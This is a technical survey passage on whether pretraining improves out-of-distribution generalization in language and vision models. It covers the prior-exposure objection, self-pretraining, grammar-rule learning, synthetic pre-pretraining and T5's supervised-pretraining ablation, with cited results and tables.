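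The limit can be hard to notice in ordinary use. The pretrained models copied strings with repeated tokens almost perfectly up to 50 tokens, although no C-RASP[pos] program exists for that task. They made small errors when copying meaningless Latin-like paragraphs of about 500 tokens. Nearly all of these errors began at a token that was followed by different tokens elsewhere in the paragraph, where a simple induction head cannot determine which comes next. The same models copied passages from recent scientific papers perfectly, probably because the meaning helped them predict the next word.

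The fine-tuning evidence comes from one fairly small, old model, and the researchers counted only training runs that fitted the training data completely. They note that a model trained on very long inputs may rarely receive a longer one, in which case the limit would seldom matter. They suggest having the model call an ordinary copying program for identifiers, DNA sequences and other long strings that must be exact.

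## Extrapolation or prior exposure

In Orhan's experiments, pretraining on web text raised T5-base's score on COGS from 32% to 83%. Pretraining may have taught the network to apply what it learns from labelled examples to new combinations of words, or it may have already exposed the network to those combinations. For example, "hedgehog" is never the object of a verb in the COGS training set, but the web crawl used to pretrain T5 almost certainly contains sentences about people seeing or feeding hedgehogs. If such exposure explains the gain, pretraining did not teach T5 to extrapolate.

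### The exposure objection

The objection has three premises:

1. An input is out-of-distribution only relative to some body of training data.
2. For a pretrained model, that body includes the pretraining corpus.
3. Large corpora contain much of what benchmarks treat as new.

If all three hold, many tests of robustness are out-of-distribution only for the models trained from scratch.

By definition, an input is novel only relative to some training data. Whether the pretraining corpus should count as part of that data depends on the question. A developer who has labelled restaurant reviews and needs to classify tweets cares about the gap between those two sources. A researcher who wants to know whether a network can work out a new combination from its parts has to make sure the network has never seen that combination, including in pretraining. Psychologists do this by asking children for the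 plural of an invented word such as "wug", because a child who says "slugs" may just be remembering the word. Even when the corpus counts, it usually supplies only part of the answer. T5's web crawl has sentences about hedgehogs, but presumably not COGS's logical notation for them, which the network still has to learn from labelled examples.

The clearest evidence on how much of a benchmark the training corpus covers comes from images. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) trained a classifier to separate photographs from drawings, paintings and other renditions. In a set of 200 million captioned web images used to train CLIP, at least 7.9% were renditions (about 16 million images), compared with at least 0.4% in ImageNet (about 5,000 images). An earlier study had removed near-duplicates of the test images from CLIP's training data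 and found that CLIP still did well. This did not rule out contamination, because at least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also trained CLIP on 57 million photographs alone, and that model did markedly worse on renditions.

In the ImageNet experiments by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, pretraining gave large gains on sketches, which are outside the support of ImageNet but common in web-scale image collections. Pretraining helped those models go beyond their labelled data, but they may have already seen sketches during pretraining.

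For text, exposure is harder to check. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, tried two methods of detecting whether the open language models OPT and OLMo2 had trained on common inference test sets. The results were mostly inconclusive but showed no sign of outright memorisation. Some tests do seem to be new. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) gives language models puzzles about the rules of invented languages. A search of eight large training corpora for 19 strings from the prompts and answers found them only in apparently unrelated contexts. This doesn't rule out that a model was trained on the rules in another form, but it makes direct recall implausible.

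### Replacing familiar words with invented ones

In 2022 Najoung Kim, Tal Linzen and Paul Smolensky measured how much T5's COGS score depended on familiar words. They replaced the words whose use COGS restricts, such as "hedgehog", with strings such as "bahufowu" in both the sentences and the logical forms. They had checked that the strings did not occur in T5's pretraining corpus. T5-base's accuracy fell from 83.3% to between 64.2% and 69.2%, depending on how they made the strings.

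In another version, they gave each restricted word a new entry in T5's vocabulary, with a vector of random numbers. These entries did not exist during pretraining, so the model had no prior exposure to the words. Accuracy fell to 32.3%.

They also wrote extra sentences that used the restricted words only as the training set had used them. These help show whether a model has trouble with the new word itself or with its new role. The table gives T5-base's accuracy in per cent and omits the tests of new sentence structures.

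| Form of the restricted words | Familiar use | New use |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English words | 97.3 | 96.3 |
| Invented strings | 69.9–78.3 | 74.0–79.8 |
| New vocabulary entries | 79.3 | 36.8 |

With invented strings, T5 was no worse at new uses than at familiar ones. The drop in accuracy therefore seems to come from the unfamiliar words themselves, not from combining them in new ways. This result supports the exposure objection less than the drop in the overall score suggests. With new vocabulary entries, accuracy fell by another 42 points when the use was new, so in that case the model did fail to generalize.

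In the version with new entries, pretraining even hurt T5-small, which scored 74.9% on the full generalization test without pretraining and 27.9% after its full pretraining. This is possibly because the pretrained layers had adapted to the vectors of ordinary words, so a random vector did not work as a noun. However, the harm did not grow steadily with the amount of pretraining text. A T5-small pretrained on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia scored 78.7%, slightly above the model without pretraining. Invented strings are also closer to what a deployed model has to handle, since it normally receives unfamiliar names and jargon as sequences of existing tokens.

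*The Validity of Evaluation Results* (Sun, Williams and Hupkes, 2023) extended the test with invented strings to SCAN's "turn left" split and to GeoQuery, a set of human-written geography questions that a model must translate into database queries. The pretrained models, T5 and BART, became much less accurate, while the models trained from scratch did not. The exposure objection predicts this difference, because a network with random weights has had no exposure to either "hedgehog" or "bahufowu".

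These results weaken the case that pretraining is necessary for new combinations. Csordás and colleagues' transformer, trained from scratch, scored 81% on the original COGS. It would outscore pretrained T5-base by more than ten points on the modified version if invented strings affect it as little as they affected the scratch models in Sun and colleagues' tests. Exposure also helps models without pretraining. When Kim and Linzen raised the number of training examples for each restricted word from one to 100, all three of their scratch-trained networks got better at using those words in new ways.

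### Images that CLIP had already learned to label

A study of image classifiers took a different approach and divided the test data by how well the pretrained model already handled it. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, used CLIP, which turns both images and captions into vectors. Before any fine-tuning, they scored each test image I against a caption T naming its correct class, such as "A photo of a dog":

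alignment = f(I) · g(T) / (‖f(I)‖ ‖g(T)‖),

where f and g are CLIP's image and text encoders. They called an image well aligned if its score was above 0.21. They discarded images below 0.15, many of which had wrong labels, and images above 0.4, which often contained the class name in writing.

The researchers then fine-tuned CLIP on several kinds of image, such as product photos and clip art, and tested it on a kind they had held out. Ordinary fine-tuning averaged 71.1% on well-aligned images and 47.0% on poorly aligned ones. CLIPood, the best single method for handling new domains, averaged 84.7% and 57.1%. LP-FT, which Kumar and colleagues proposed to remedy distorted features, scored 47.7% on the poorly aligned images, barely better than ordinary fine-tuning.

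Part of the gap reflects the difficulty of the images, because even a model that also trained on labelled images from the held-out domain scored 91.0% on the well-aligned part and only 75.8% on the poorly aligned part. CLIPood fell 6.3 points short of this upper bound on well-aligned images and 18.7 points short on poorly aligned ones. The shortfall on poorly aligned images varied greatly between datasets. CLIPood scored 19.9% against an upper bound of 83.2% on pictures from wildlife cameras, but slightly exceeded the upper bound on pictures of household and office objects.

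The split also nearly guarantees the result. A high alignment score means that CLIP already places an image near its correct label, and the researchers chose 0.21 as the cutoff because accuracy after fine-tuning began to rise there. The experiment does show that fine-tuning on other domains seldom teaches the model what it failed to learn in pretraining.

Teterwak and colleagues also found that alignment predicted accuracy after fine-tuning much better than exposure to similar images did. They estimated exposure from each test image's similarity to its nearest neighbour among 400 million web images of the kind used to train CLIP. Having similar images in the corpus is evidently not enough if the model did not learn to connect them with the right words.

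### Varying exposure during pretraining

Researchers can test exposure more directly by controlling the corpus. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, generated arithmetic word problems in which they could vary the story and the number of operations separately. For example, a problem about animals in zoos and one about teachers in schools could require the same arithmetic.

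The researchers pretrained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of these problems and their worked solutions. The zoo problems needed 2 to 20 operations, while the school problems needed only two and made up 0%, 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the corpus, depending on the model. The researchers then trained every model with reinforcement learning on about 200,000 problems, half of them school problems with up to 20 operations. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of 128 attempts got every step right.

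With 0% or 0.1% of school problems in pretraining, the models failed to transfer their skill from zoo problems to school problems, even though half the later training was about schools. With 1%, they succeeded even on problems with 20 operations. A likely reason for the failure is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen what led to a correct answer, so it has nothing to strengthen in a model that never solves a school problem. Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions might not have the same limit, but the experiment did not include it. The 1% was a substantial amount, roughly 100 million tokens.

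The kind of exposure mattered as well as the amount. In another run, school problems again made up only 0.1% of pretraining but covered the full range from 2 to 20 operations. The model transferred well to school problems even when reinforcement learning used only zoo problems.

The same study has evidence against the strongest form of the exposure objection. Some models saw problems with at most 10 operations in pretraining, 11 to 14 in reinforcement learning and 15 to 20 in testing. In the most favourable case, reinforcement learning raised the share of test problems solved by more than 22 percentage points. The test problems were longer than any in either stage of training, so the models did extrapolate, at least over a short distance. Reinforcement learning on problems with 17 to 20 operations brought little progress, because those problems were too far beyond what the models could already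 do.

*LittleLearner* (Li, Zeller and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to natural text. It filtered a web corpus down to 88 billion tokens suitable for American elementary schools (up to Grade 5). On a separate set of 6,000 passages above Grade 5, the filter let through 2.48%, and only three of the passages it let through contained concepts that were truly too advanced. A model with 5 billion parameters, trained on the filtered corpus, answered that "Schrödinger's cat is a cat with two faces." A control model had the same architecture and training procedure but used unfiltered text.

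Li and colleagues trained the model in three sizes and tested it on mathematics. Larger models did much better on elementary problems and somewhat better on those from Grades 6 and 7, which partly build on elementary arithmetic. On Grade 8 problems, all three sizes scored close to zero. Even with 1,024 attempts at each problem, the largest model solved fewer than half as many Grade 8 problems as the control. Further training with reinforcement learning helped only modestly above Grade 5, and using unfiltered problems instead of elementary ones made no difference.

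This supports the view that pretraining sets limits that later training seldom extends far. However, Grade 8 mathematics requires concepts and notation that a pupil could not be expected to work out from elementary texts, so failing at it shows a lack of knowledge more than an inability to recombine existing knowledge. The filter also rejected about 65% of genuine elementary passages, mostly longer ones with harder words, so the model's training text was simpler in style as well as in content.

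### When exposure is not enough

Typos can lower a language model's accuracy even though spelling mistakes are common on the web, which suggests that prior exposure is not all that matters. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, added single-character typos to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. With typos in 5% of the words, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 66.7% to 51.0%, and that of GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small reasoning model from 2025, fell from 91.3% to 86.5%. Random typos may differ from those people make, so the models may have been trained on fewer like them. Suresh and colleagues say it is hard to define out-of-distribution data for a heavily pretrained model. They trained a small network from scratch on machine-written stories that should contain no typos, so that typos would be out of distribution for it.

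Models with almost identical exposure can also behave very differently. Wen, Wu and colleagues tested checkpoints from OLMo3-32B's pretraining in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026). In one test, the prompt contains three arithmetic problems whose answers are 1, 2 and 3, followed by 68 − 60. The correct answer is 8, but a model that continues the pattern answers 4. Accuracy was 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion, although performance on ordinary benchmarks was stable.

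Each of those steps added less than 1% to the text the model had already trained on, and the new text was drawn at random from the same corpus, so total exposure cannot explain the swings. Wen and colleagues suggest that general and superficial ways of solving a task compete for limited capacity, and that the most recent data can shift the model from one to the other. If so, the corpus still matters, but a list of its contents would not be enough to predict how the model behaves.

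### How far tests of robustness agree

The choice of test can determine whether pretraining appears to help. On SCAN's "add jump" split, Sun and colleagues measured 95.0% for T5 but only 0.4% for BART, which is also pretrained, and 0.1% for a transformer trained from scratch. On COGS, T5 and BART scored 82.9% and 78.6%, while the transformer trained from scratch scored 56.1%. Testing only BART would suggest that pretraining is useless for new combinations if the test were SCAN, but very valuable if it were COGS.

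Sun and colleagues used Kendall's τ to compare the rankings of six kinds of model on 18 such splits. This measure is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The average τ was 0.22 between different splits and 0.76 between repeats of the same split with different random seeds. Only 10 of the 153 pairs of splits scored above 0.7. Rankings agreed more between datasets written by people (0.54) than between artificial ones (0.22). Each τ is rough because it is based on only six models, but the average is too low for one split to substitute for the others.

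Those rankings mix good and bad models, so some of the agreement may come from overall quality. Boglioni and colleagues removed that factor. They fine-tuned OPT and OLMo2 on 32, 64 or 128 examples from MNLI or SNLI and measured accuracy on seven other inference datasets throughout training. For each dataset, they predicted accuracy from the model's accuracy on the training task, subtracted the prediction from the observed accuracy, and correlated the results between datasets. This resembles effective robustness, except that the baseline comes from different points in the fine-tuning of pretrained models.

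The correlations had no consistent pattern. Scores on two test sets could rise and fall together for one model and move in opposite directions for another, and larger models did not agree with each other more. Which model had the higher final score also depended on the test set. After training on SNLI, the largest OLMo2 model beat the largest OPT model by 69.6% to 49.7% on PAWS, where chance is 50%, but lost by 60.7% to 76.8% on SciTail, a set built from science questions. Different exposure to the test sets could be one reason, but the contamination checks were inconclusive. Either way, a gain on HANS or on film reviews is evidence about that shift but little evidence of robustness in general.

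### Coverage as a form of robustness

A defender of pretraining can accept much of the exposure objection but deny that it matters in practice. If a classifier handles tweets because its pretraining corpus was full of tweets, its users still get the right answers, and nobody had to label any tweets. The model is still robust to inputs that differ from its labelled data. Broad coverage is also a sensible goal for developers, since they rarely know which inputs a model will receive.

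This reply is sound for inputs that resemble the corpus, but it gives no reason to expect the same accuracy on a company's private documents, a new technical vocabulary or events after the corpus ends. Even pretraining on hundreds of millions of images left many of the wildlife photographs misclassified. Good scores on familiar inputs can hide such failures, and developers who cannot search the corpus may not know which inputs are familiar.

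### How to separate the two explanations

The most direct test is to pretrain the same architecture on two versions of the corpus, one complete and one with a kind of input removed. Researchers would then fine-tune both models on the same labels and test them on the removed kind of input, alongside a model trained from scratch. If only the model pretrained on the full corpus outperforms the one trained from scratch, prior exposure explains the advantage. If the model pretrained on the filtered corpus does too, it learned something during pretraining that extends to new inputs.

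The filter has to remove every input of the kind being tested, since removing only near-duplicates left millions of drawings in CLIP's training data. Researchers also have to replace the removed text with an equal amount of other text, or the filtered model will have less training data.

*Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) describes a version of this method for grammar, called filtered corpus training. One filter removes every sentence whose subject contains a prepositional phrase, such as "The cake on the table burned". A model trained on the remaining sentences is then tested on whether it can tell grammatical sentences of this kind from ungrammatical ones. Using the same filter with COGS could show whether pretrained models handle these subjects only because their pretraining data included them, as Jabbar and colleagues believe.

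According to *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (2024), Patil and colleagues used filtered corpora to provide evidence that language models succeed on tests of grammar partly by generalizing from other sentences. Because these tests cover only grammar, they don't show how much a model fine-tuned for sentiment or inference depends on prior exposure.

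## What in pretraining does the work: the objective or the text

Pretraining combines an outside corpus with a prediction objective. Filtering the corpus tests what the text contributes. But training on the prediction objective might help a network even if the text added no new information. If so, a developer with only a labelled dataset could get most of the benefit without an outside corpus.

### Pretraining on the task's own inputs

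Self-pretraining applies the usual pretraining objective to the downstream task's own training text instead of a separate corpus. Krishna and colleagues tried it on ten datasets, from 27 megabytes of news to 1.4 gigabytes of product reviews. Their main model was ELECTRA-Small, which has 14 million parameters. During pretraining, one network fills in masked words and a second learns to detect which words differ from the original. Only the second network is fine-tuned.

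The table shows accuracy in per cent for four sets of starting weights. The Wikipedia sample contained as much text as the task's own training set.

| Dataset | Random | Self-pretrained | Wikipedia sample | Books and all of Wikipedia | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (topics) | 91.8 | 94.3 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 131% |
| MNLI (inference) | 65.5 | 78.4 | 78.6 | 82.3 | 77% |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 50.0 | 97.5 | 97.4 | 97.3 | 100% |
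| Discovery (linking words) | 17.0 | 22.4 | 22.5 | 24.6 | 71% |

The last column is the researchers' measure of how much of the usual gain self-pretraining achieves:

benefit = (self-pretrained − random) / (standard − random),

where "standard" is the model pretrained on books and Wikipedia. On MNLI this is 12.9 points out of 16.8, or 77%. The average over all ten datasets was 103.7%, and the self-pretrained model beat the standard one on seven of them.

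The average ratio overstates how well self-pretraining did, because a ratio can be large when the gap in scores is small. The 131% on AG News reflects a lead of 0.6 points, while the 77% on MNLI reflects a deficit of 3.9. In raw scores, the self-pretrained models were about 0.4 points behind on average. On question answering, named entity recognition and commonsense inference, self-pretraining gave only about 40% to 80% of the usual gain.

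The 50.0% on PAWS probably reflects how hard this transformer is to train from random weights, rather than a limit on what a model can learn from the labels. DIIN, a small network that starts from word vectors, learned to rank PAWS pairs well from labels.

Still, the objective accounts for much of the gain on these tests. The choice of text mattered less, since pretraining on a Wikipedia sample worked about as well for MNLI as pretraining on the task's own sentences. The network also didn't need to be pretrained on the same examples it was later fine-tuned on. When Krishna and colleagues split each dataset in half, they got the best results by pretraining on one half and fine-tuning on the other.

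These are mostly tests on the reference distribution, so they are weak evidence about robustness. Krishna and colleagues moved models between datasets, and in 88% of cases pretraining on one dataset gave at least half the gain from standard pretraining on another. But they fine-tuned each model on the new dataset's labels before testing it, so no model faced a shift without adaptation. Models with equal accuracy on familiar data may also behave differently elsewhere. A self-pretrained model and a standard one made mistakes on different inputs more often than two models with the same kind of pretraining did.

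### Long sequences

Self-pretraining also changes which architecture seems best. Long Range Arena is a set of six classification tasks with inputs of about 1,000 to 16,000 symbols, such as film reviews split into characters and pictures flattened into a row of pixels. Transformers had done badly on it, which encouraged researchers to design alternatives. One of these, S4, reads a sequence u step by step and keeps a running state x:

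xₙ = A xₙ₋₁ + B uₙ,  yₙ = C xₙ.

Its designers chose the initial values so that the influence of early inputs fades slowly.

*Never Train from Scratch* (Amos, Berant and Gupta, 2023) compared a transformer with S4 on six tasks, with and without self-pretraining on each task's inputs. Trained from random weights, the transformer averaged 74.3% and S4 86.1%. After self-pretraining, they averaged 86.2% and 86.8%, and the transformer was ahead on three of the six tasks. Most of the apparent difference between the architectures had come from their starting weights. Self-pretraining kept its advantage when models trained from scratch received the same amount of computation.

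In ListOps, one of the tasks, the model must compute the value of nested operations such as taking the maximum of a list. The numbers are random, so a network can rarely work out a masked one from its neighbours. Self-pretraining nevertheless raised a small transformer's score from 36.4% to 59.8%. Factual knowledge can't explain that gain. The network may have learned to track the structure of the lists, although the experiment doesn't show this directly. Again, the test inputs were neither longer nor more unusual than the training inputs.

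### Training on labels and retrieved text together

*NLP From Scratch Without Large-Scale Pretraining* (2021) describes TLM, a method that keeps both the self-supervised objective and the general text but uses much less text. TLM uses each of the task's training examples as a search query to retrieve similar documents from a general corpus. The search doesn't use the labels, and it returns a tiny part of the corpus. TLM then trains BERT's architecture from random weights on two losses at once, one for predicting masked words in the retrieved and task texts and one for predicting the task's labels.

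The method removes the separate pretraining stage but still relies on outside text and word prediction, so even excellent results would not show that labels alone are enough. Retrieval could also narrow the model's coverage, because documents chosen for their resemblance to restaurant reviews are unlikely to include many tweets about phone batteries.

*Tiny language models* (2025) reports that, for small models, pretraining helps less when the pretraining text lacks tokens that the classification task uses. As the researchers removed more of those tokens, accuracy fell towards that of a model without pretraining.

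### Two rules for forming a question

Better evidence on generalization comes from a grammar task in which the training data fit two rules. The model has to turn a statement into a question:

- **Statement:** "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait."
- **Question:** "Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait?"

A linear rule would move the first auxiliary verb to the front. English uses a structural rule, which moves the main verb's auxiliary. Both rules would move "does" here, but they differ on "My walrus who doesn't sing does move", where the structural rule gives "Does my walrus who doesn't sing move?" and the linear rule gives "Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?"

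Every question in the training set fits both rules. The test set contains only statements for which the two rules give different questions, and the score is how often the model chooses the right first word. A model that follows the linear rule therefore gets 100% on ordinary test data and 0% on this test. In the usual dataset, half of the 100,000 training examples ask the model to copy a statement. Some of those statements have a clause after the subject, as in "the walrus that doesn't sing", so the model has seen this type of sentence but never its question form.

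*Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) found that transformers trained from scratch had a strong bias toward the linear rule. It concluded that transformers succeed at grammar mainly because of huge training sets, not their architecture. *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (Murty, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) then showed that transformers can learn the structural rule from the same kind of data if they are trained for much longer. Earlier researchers had stopped training when accuracy on familiar sentences levelled off, at which point accuracy on the new questions was still below 40%. After 300,000 steps, mean accuracy on the new questions reached 80%, and several runs were nearly perfect. Networks of medium depth did best, while those with very few or very many layers usually failed.

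Long training was not the whole explanation. Murty and colleagues had also used a different objective from the earlier studies, as Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*. A sequence-to-sequence model learns only to produce the question. A language model learns to predict every token, including those in the statement. For the walrus example, which has 21 tokens with the question starting at the twelfth, the language modelling loss is

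−Σᵢ log p(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁), for i = 1 to 21,

while the sequence-to-sequence loss includes only the terms from i = 12 onwards.

Ahuja and colleagues compared five objectives on five grammar tasks, using the same number of training steps for each. Almost every model scored close to 100% on familiar sentences. Only language modelling consistently led models to learn the structural rule, with about 75% accuracy on English questions. An older recurrent network also learned the rule with language modelling and failed with the sequence-to-sequence objective, so the effect isn't specific to transformers.

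Predicting the input makes a model more likely to learn the structural rule, but isn't always necessary. One alternative objective used the same left-to-right network as language modelling but counted only errors in the output. With twelve layers, it averaged 60% on English questions, and three of its five runs were perfect. It matched language modelling on German questions and on turning active sentences into passive ones, at least with some settings.

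A possible reason is that the copying examples teach a language model more. A sequence-to-sequence model can copy the difficult statements from its input, but a language model has to predict them before it has seen them, which is easier if it knows which verb goes with which noun. Ahuja and colleagues offer a related explanation based on simplicity. They wrote grammars for a simpler agreement task and scored each by how well it fitted the sentences and how compact it was. Transformers learned the structural rule when a structural grammar scored best, and failed to learn it in a case where a linear grammar scored best.

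All of these networks started from random weights and were trained only on the task's data, so the result is good evidence that a self-supervised objective can change how a model generalizes, even without an outside corpus. It also supports the idea that ordinary pretraining helps with this shift. Ahuja and colleagues avoided pretrained networks because Aaron Mueller and colleagues had found in 2022 that pretraining makes models more likely to follow structural rules.

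The linear rule stays in the network after the model stops following it. Ahuja and colleagues took a partly trained network that was 30% accurate on the new questions and switched off different sets of its attention heads. The network scored 100% with one set of heads remaining and 0% with another, so it contained both rules, and it kept both through most of training. When the researchers added 10,000 examples that fitted only the structural rule, the full network generalized perfectly after a few thousand steps, and they could no longer find a part of it that followed the linear rule. A modest number of informative labels therefore removed the need for very long training.

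### The same objective with different sentences

Whether language modelling produces the structural rule depends on the training text. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) kept the objective and the question examples the same and changed only the statements the networks learned to copy. They trained 50 networks on each version of the data, and every network was perfect on familiar sentences.

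None of the 50 networks learned the structural rule without copying examples, or when the copied statements had extra clauses only at the end, as in "the dogs that do wait". In such sentences, a verb usually follows its subject closely, so nearby words are enough to predict it. Most networks learned the rule when the copied statements had a clause between the subject and its verb. Predicting those verbs requires the network to connect words across the clause.

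Mixtures of the two kinds of statement made training unstable. Some runs alternated between the rules while their accuracy on familiar data stayed the same, and the runs that settled ended at either 0% or 100%. With too few distinct sentence structures, networks memorised individual patterns and followed neither rule. In this task, both the objective and the text mattered, because predicting whole sentences taught the structural rule only if some of the sentences made structure useful.

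Long training has limits in other tasks too. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, trained transformers on invented facts that combine in two steps, such as finding a person's wife and then her year of birth. The networks learned all the individual facts but practised combining only 95% of them. After about a million training steps, they could also combine the rest. Adding practice questions about those remaining facts produced the same internal solution within 300,000 training steps. But when the networks later learned new facts, they could use them in the first step of a combination but not in the second. These transformers reused the same weights in every layer, and ordinary ones may do worse.

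### Code, timing and variety

Models also learn different things from different real pretraining corpora. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2025), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, pretrained models of 374 million parameters on mixtures of web text and program code. They replaced some of the 132 billion tokens of text with code in one series, and added code while keeping all the text in another.

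More code in the pretraining data improved results on COGS. The clearest gain was on new sentence structures in a version of the benchmark with simpler logical notation, where the fitted trend rises by about 15 to 17 percentage points from no code to all code. In the original notation, accuracy on new structures stayed near zero. The models did not get better at balancing brackets, so the gain probably wasn't just fluency in formal notation. Orhan's model pretrained mainly on code had also nearly matched the English one on COGS.

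But pretraining on code made models worse at turning active English sentences into passive ones, even when the amount of English text stayed the same. It also lowered scores on general knowledge and word meanings. A corpus that helps with new combinations in one output format can hurt in another, which makes it hard to rank corpora by how much they improve robustness.

Even the order of the text can matter. Wen and colleagues tested whether they could control OLMo 3's swings between solving problems and continuing superficial patterns by choosing its training data. They continued pretraining the 32-billion-parameter version on text that had earlier coincided with one behaviour or the other. The model kept switching when the text was chosen at random, but each selected set kept it steadily in the intended mode. The objective was the same in every run, so the difference came from the text.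 The test was preliminary, though, because it used only one arithmetic puzzle and the researchers had selected the text by its effect on that puzzle.

More text did not always mean better generalization. After fine-tuning on mathematics, a checkpoint pretrained on 4.5 trillion tokens scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, while one pretrained on 4.9 trillion scored 29.8%. Wen and colleagues had picked these two checkpoints because they behaved so differently on the simple tests.

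Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, isolated the effect of variety in a task with no natural language. A network sees three tokens in the pattern ABA or ABB, then the first two tokens of a new example, which it has to complete in the same pattern. If the arbitrary tokens were words, "cat dog dog, sun moon" would require "moon". In the most biased training sets, half of the vocabulary appeared only in role A and the other half only in role B. The test swapped these roles, so a network that had memorised each token's role would fail.

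Networks trained on fully biased data, with no counterexamples, failed the test when the vocabulary had 100 tokens but passed when it was much larger. Memorising the roles of thousands of tokens is probably harder than checking which earlier token the third one repeats. A plain network without attention showed the same pattern, so the transformer architecture was not responsible.

These networks had no pretraining, so the result is encouraging for training from scratch, but it may not extend to shortcuts such as word overlap in MNLI. Word overlap is a single simple feature, and a larger vocabulary doesn't make it harder to learn. The networks also trained on millions of program-generated examples, which few developers have for a real task.

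### Pretraining on artificial data

If pretraining works partly by teaching general skills, the corpus might not need to contain language. To test this, researchers have briefly trained networks, before ordinary pretraining, on sequences from simple programs, such as ones that sort numbers, remove duplicates or produce matching brackets.

*Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) found that a warm-up of 0.1% to 0.3% of the training tokens was enough to improve models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. With a warm-up, a model needed only 55% as much web text, 67% as much program code, or 86% as much simple mathematics to reach the same loss.

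The benefit depended on the structure of the sequences. In tests with small transformers, training on bracket sequences first raised accuracy at finding one item in a long list from 10% to 98%. Shuffling the artificial sequences, which kept the same tokens but destroyed their order, eliminated the gains on such tests. Shuffling the trained weights within each layer also removed most of the benefit, so the benefit came from more than the size of the weights. However, the training and test data for these skills came from the same source, so the tests did not measure robustness.

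This kind of warm-up is not always self-supervised. When a program supplied both an input and its answer, Jiang and colleagues counted only errors in the answer. Training on sorting is then closer to supervised pretraining, with a program supplying unlimited labels.

A warm-up can also improve a model without lowering its loss on ordinary text. In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026) used sequences that add items to a stack and remove the most recent item first. The network has to give the stack's final contents. If a sequence adds A and B, removes one item and adds C, the answer is A and C. Using about 1% of the token budget for this task raised a 135-million-parameter model's score by up to 3.9 F1 points on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require two to four reasoning steps, while its loss on ordinary text was about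 the same as without the warm-up.

The model improved on questions where each step depends on the last, but not consistently on questions that compare separate facts. The gains also depended on small details. Replacing the stack with a queue, where the oldest item leaves first, made the model worse than having no warm-up. Mixing the stack sequences into ordinary pretraining was far less effective than putting them first, and adding them afterwards gave no benefit. The starting weights for language training evidently matter here, much as they do for fine-tuning.

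*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) tested the theory that bracket sequences teach a general sense of grammar. The experiments used models of up to 7 billion parameters and up to 100 billion tokens of ordinary pretraining. At 3 billion parameters, a bracket warm-up improved the average score on ten benchmarks by 1.3 points. In a longer run, it saved at least 21 billion tokens while using about 1% of the computation. An equally long warm-up on ordinary text made almost no difference.

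All twelve combinations of model size and corpus improved at repeating a list of nouns from earlier in the text, seven of them stably, but only one showed a stable improvement at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Better grammar therefore does not explain the gain. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that useful warm-ups teach a network to retrieve specific items from far back. This fits the result for brackets, since each closing bracket has to match an earlier opening one. It is less clear why a queue fails, because a queue also requires the network to recover earlier items.

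Results also conflict for the task of removing duplicates. Jiang and colleagues found that it helped with both language and code, but in Yamaguchi and colleagues' experiments it lowered the benchmark average by 7.2 points. The models and training settings differed, so it is too early to say which artificial tasks are reliably useful.

Artificial data has not replaced text in any of these experiments on language. Yamaguchi and colleagues even found that the benefit of the bracket warm-up depended on text. On one corpus, the warm-up gained 1.9 points with the full mixture, but only 0.2 without the web text, when only code and mathematics remained.

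## Labelled data at scale in place of unlabelled text

Self-pretraining uses a self-supervised objective without an outside corpus, whereas supervised pretraining uses outside data but learns only from labels. The multi-task experiments by Tu and colleagues all started from pretrained networks, so they don't show whether labels alone would be enough. The best evidence that labels alone can be enough comes from speech recognition, because the web contains hundreds of thousands of hours of audio that people have transcribed.

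### Pretraining T5 on labelled tasks

For text, the most direct test is an ablation in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), which introduced T5. The standard model had 220 million parameters and, before fine-tuning, learned to fill in missing words in about 34 billion tokens of web text. In one variant, the researchers replaced the web text with a mixture of all their labelled tasks, pretrained for the same number of steps, and fine-tuned on each task as usual.

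They drew examples from task m, which has eₘ examples, with probability

rₘ = min(eₘ, K) / Σ min(eₙ, K),

where K was 524,288. Without this cap, large datasets such as the one for English–French translation would have crowded out the small ones.

| Pretraining | GLUE | SQuAD | SuperGLUE | English–German | English–French | English–Romanian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2 | 50.3 | 53.0 | 25.9 | 39.8 | 24.0 |
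| Labelled tasks only | 79.9 | 77.4 | 65.4 | 26.8 | 40.1 | 28.0 |
| Web text only | 83.3 | 80.9 | 71.4 | 27.0 | 39.8 | 27.7 |
| Web text and labelled tasks | 83.1 | 80.3 | 71.0 | 27.1 | 39.8 | 28.1 |

The GLUE and SuperGLUE scores are averages over collections of language-understanding tasks, and the SQuAD score is the percentage of answers that exactly match a reference answer. The translation scores are in BLEU, which measures how closely a translation's wording matches a reference translation.

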